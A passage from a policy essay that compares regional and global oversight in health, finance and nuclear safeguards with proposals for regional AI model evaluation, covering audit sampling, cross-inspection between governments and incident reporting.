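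Both Africa CDC and WHO can also declare an emergency. On 13 August 2024, Africa CDC declared one over mpox, a viral disease that was spreading from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and WHO did so the next day. They published a joint response plan in September with a budget of almost $600 million. A year later, WHO ended its emergency but Africa CDC kept its own in place. Two declarations can confuse donors and the public, but the difference here was defensible, because a disease can stop being an extraordinary threat to the world while remaining a serious one in Africa.

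Vaccine approval caused a more serious delay. The US had approved an mpox vaccine in 2019, but UNICEF and Gavi, which buy vaccines for poor countries, usually wait for WHO's approval. WHO did not approve the vaccine until September 2024. Africa CDC's power to declare an emergency did not let it make the main buyers accept the US approval.

### Finance: neighbours who grade one another

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989, sets 40 recommendations for stopping money laundering and terrorist financing. It has about 40 members, and nine regional bodies extend its system to more than 200 jurisdictions. These bodies assess their own members using FATF's method. A team of mostly foreign officials studies a country's laws, visits the country, and grades it on the 40 recommendations and on 11 measures of how well its system works in practice. The regional body's members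 then debate and adopt the team's report.

Nigeria is an example of how a regional finding can have worldwide effects. The West African body adopted its assessment of Nigeria in 2021. FATF put the country on its grey list of countries with weaknesses in February 2023 and removed it in October 2025, after reforms. Foreign banks tend to check customers from listed countries more closely, which makes payments slower and more expensive, so governments try hard to get off the list.

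FATF reported in 2022 that 76% of assessed countries had satisfactorily put its recommendations into law or policy, up from 36% in 2012. The countries' results in practice were much worse. A safety institute can similarly publish every required procedure and still miss dangerous behaviour.

Critics say the regional assessments vary in quality. Some regional bodies have few staff and struggle to find trained assessors, and assessors may hesitate to fail a neighbouring country whose officials will assess theirs next. FATF reviews reports for quality and consistency, and in 2022 it made strengthening the regional bodies a priority. Some variation will remain because the method relies on judgement. Graders in the Network's exercises also marked similar answers differently.

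### What the working arrangements have in common

| Field | What the region does | What the global body does | Why others accept the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear safeguards | Inspects and keeps accounts | Sets global criteria, measures and concludes for itself | The IAEA makes its own measurements |
| Aviation | Supplies inspectors or certifies designs | Sets minimum standards and audits states | Treaty duty, and audits of each state |
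| Health | Trains, buys and warns | Receives notifications, declares global emergencies and approves vaccines | Partly unsettled |
| Finance | Assesses its members | Sets the method, reviews quality and lists weak countries | A common method and review by outsiders |

In nuclear safeguards, aviation and finance, regional staff can judge a plant, an airline authority or a bank regulator against a global standard. Marzo's conditions for a successful regional safeguards system include compatible criteria, a robust legal framework, independence from governments, technical ability, and lasting political and financial support. His list comes from nuclear inspection, but the Pacific and West African bodies need most of the same things.

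Defined roles also matter. Euratom's experience suggests that a general promise to avoid duplication achieves little, since Euratom and the IAEA had one for about 20 years before they decided which inspector would do which job.

In finance and aviation, an unfavorable assessment costs a country money, which gives its government a reason to improve but also to press for a more favorable one. Outsiders therefore need to check regional bodies' work when the stakes are high.

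### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Writers on AI often look to these global bodies. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) draws lessons from the IAEA, the WHO, the WTO and the UN's climate panel. Zeng Yi, of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, led the programme that produced it. They think the IAEA's mix of inspection and technical assistance offers ideas for checking compliance in AI, and they want a system centred on the UN.

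The comparison is useful, but it makes some of the institutions look more effective than they are. The WTO appears as an example of binding and efficient dispute settlement, although its appeals body no longer works. The IAEA comparison has a more basic problem, because AI has no equivalent of the nuclear inspector's accounts. A theft of 4 kg of plutonium leaves the closing stock 4 kg short, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so comparing opening and closing stocks would not reveal the theft. Inspectors could count AI chips, which are physical objects, but they could not learn from the count what a model trained on those chips can do.

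AI evaluators also lack an agreed line between safe and unsafe. The Network's guidance helps two institutes run a test the same way, but it does not specify what score should stop a release. A regional AI body could therefore follow the guidance and still have no global standard for passing or failing a model.

Argentina and Brazil agreed by treaty to IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear activities, and the IAEA can report violations to the UN Security Council. No government has given an international body comparable rights over AI models. The nearest equivalent, the EU's AI Office, gets its powers only from EU law.

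The nuclear treaty between Argentina and Brazil would be harder to copy for AI because the most capable models belong to a few companies, mostly in the US and China. Argentina and Brazil each had nuclear plants that the other wanted to inspect, so both gained from opening them. Southeast Asian and African governments have no comparable AI models to open in return. They could offer access to their markets, as countries do with foreign airlines, but an AI developer can leave a small market more easily than an airline can avoid the airspace around its home.

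Another difference is that nuclear safeguards change more slowly than AI. ABACC developed a cheaper and less intrusive way to sample uranium gas. It was already promoting the method in 2015, according to NTI, but inspectors first used it routinely in 2024, and ABACC was still seeking the IAEA's approval for routine use that year. Euratom's 2005 reporting rules stayed in force until July 2025, according to the European Commission's *New Euratom Safeguards Regulation apply 6 July 2025* (2025), and the reform took 19 months from proposal to entry into force. OpenAI, by contrast, went from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra within about three months, so an AI test that took nine years to reach routine use would come too late to be useful.

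This objection is weaker for systems that governments use for a long time. A welfare ministry may keep the same scoring program for years, so auditors would have time to agree on a method and return to check whether the ministry had fixed any faults they found.

### What regions can still borrow

"One job, one person" transfers well to tests of public models if evaluators keep full records. Suppose Kenya's institute grades 1,000 answers in Kiswahili and Tanzania wants to rely on the grades. A Tanzanian team could regrade a random sample of 60, which takes 6% of the work of regrading them all. If 5% of all the grades were wrong, the team would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95). This resembles the statistical auditing that Marzo wants the IAEA to apply to regional findings.

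A second evaluator that only regrades the first one's tests can catch careless marking, but not a hazard that the questions never covered. Where a miss would be catastrophic, as in the Boeing case, the second evaluator still needs some questions of its own. The two evaluators can share computers and routine checks without sharing every method, as ABACC and the IAEA share cameras but reach separate conclusions.

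Cross-inspection could also work for AI systems that governments buy. Malaysia and Indonesia, for example, could audit each other's hospital AI systems. Both countries would have something to inspect, which is not true of frontier models. They could keep a list of trained specialists in universities, hospitals and banks to call on when needed, as ABACC does with nuclear engineers. The specialists would have to declare their ties to AI companies, and an outside body should recheck some of the audits in case the two countries were too lenient with each other.

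Regions should decide in advance who issues warnings. AI has no equivalent of the duty to notify WHO of a dangerous outbreak. The World Internet Conference reports that documented AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024, but the figures come from an Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development monitor that relies on news coverage. Part of the rise may therefore reflect more press attention, and the monitor misses incidents that reporters never hear about. A regional office could require confidential reports from its members' ministries and pass serious ones to other regions. It should be free to keep a warning in force after the global danger has passed, as Africa CDC did with mpox, as long as it says who is still at risk.

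To guard against a dispute like the one over the Additional Protocol, a regional AI agreement could state from the start that membership does not exempt anyone from stricter global rules, and that members will review their own tests within a year of any worldwide agreement on testing. Governments could still refuse to join the global scheme, but they would find it harder to use the regional body as their excuse.
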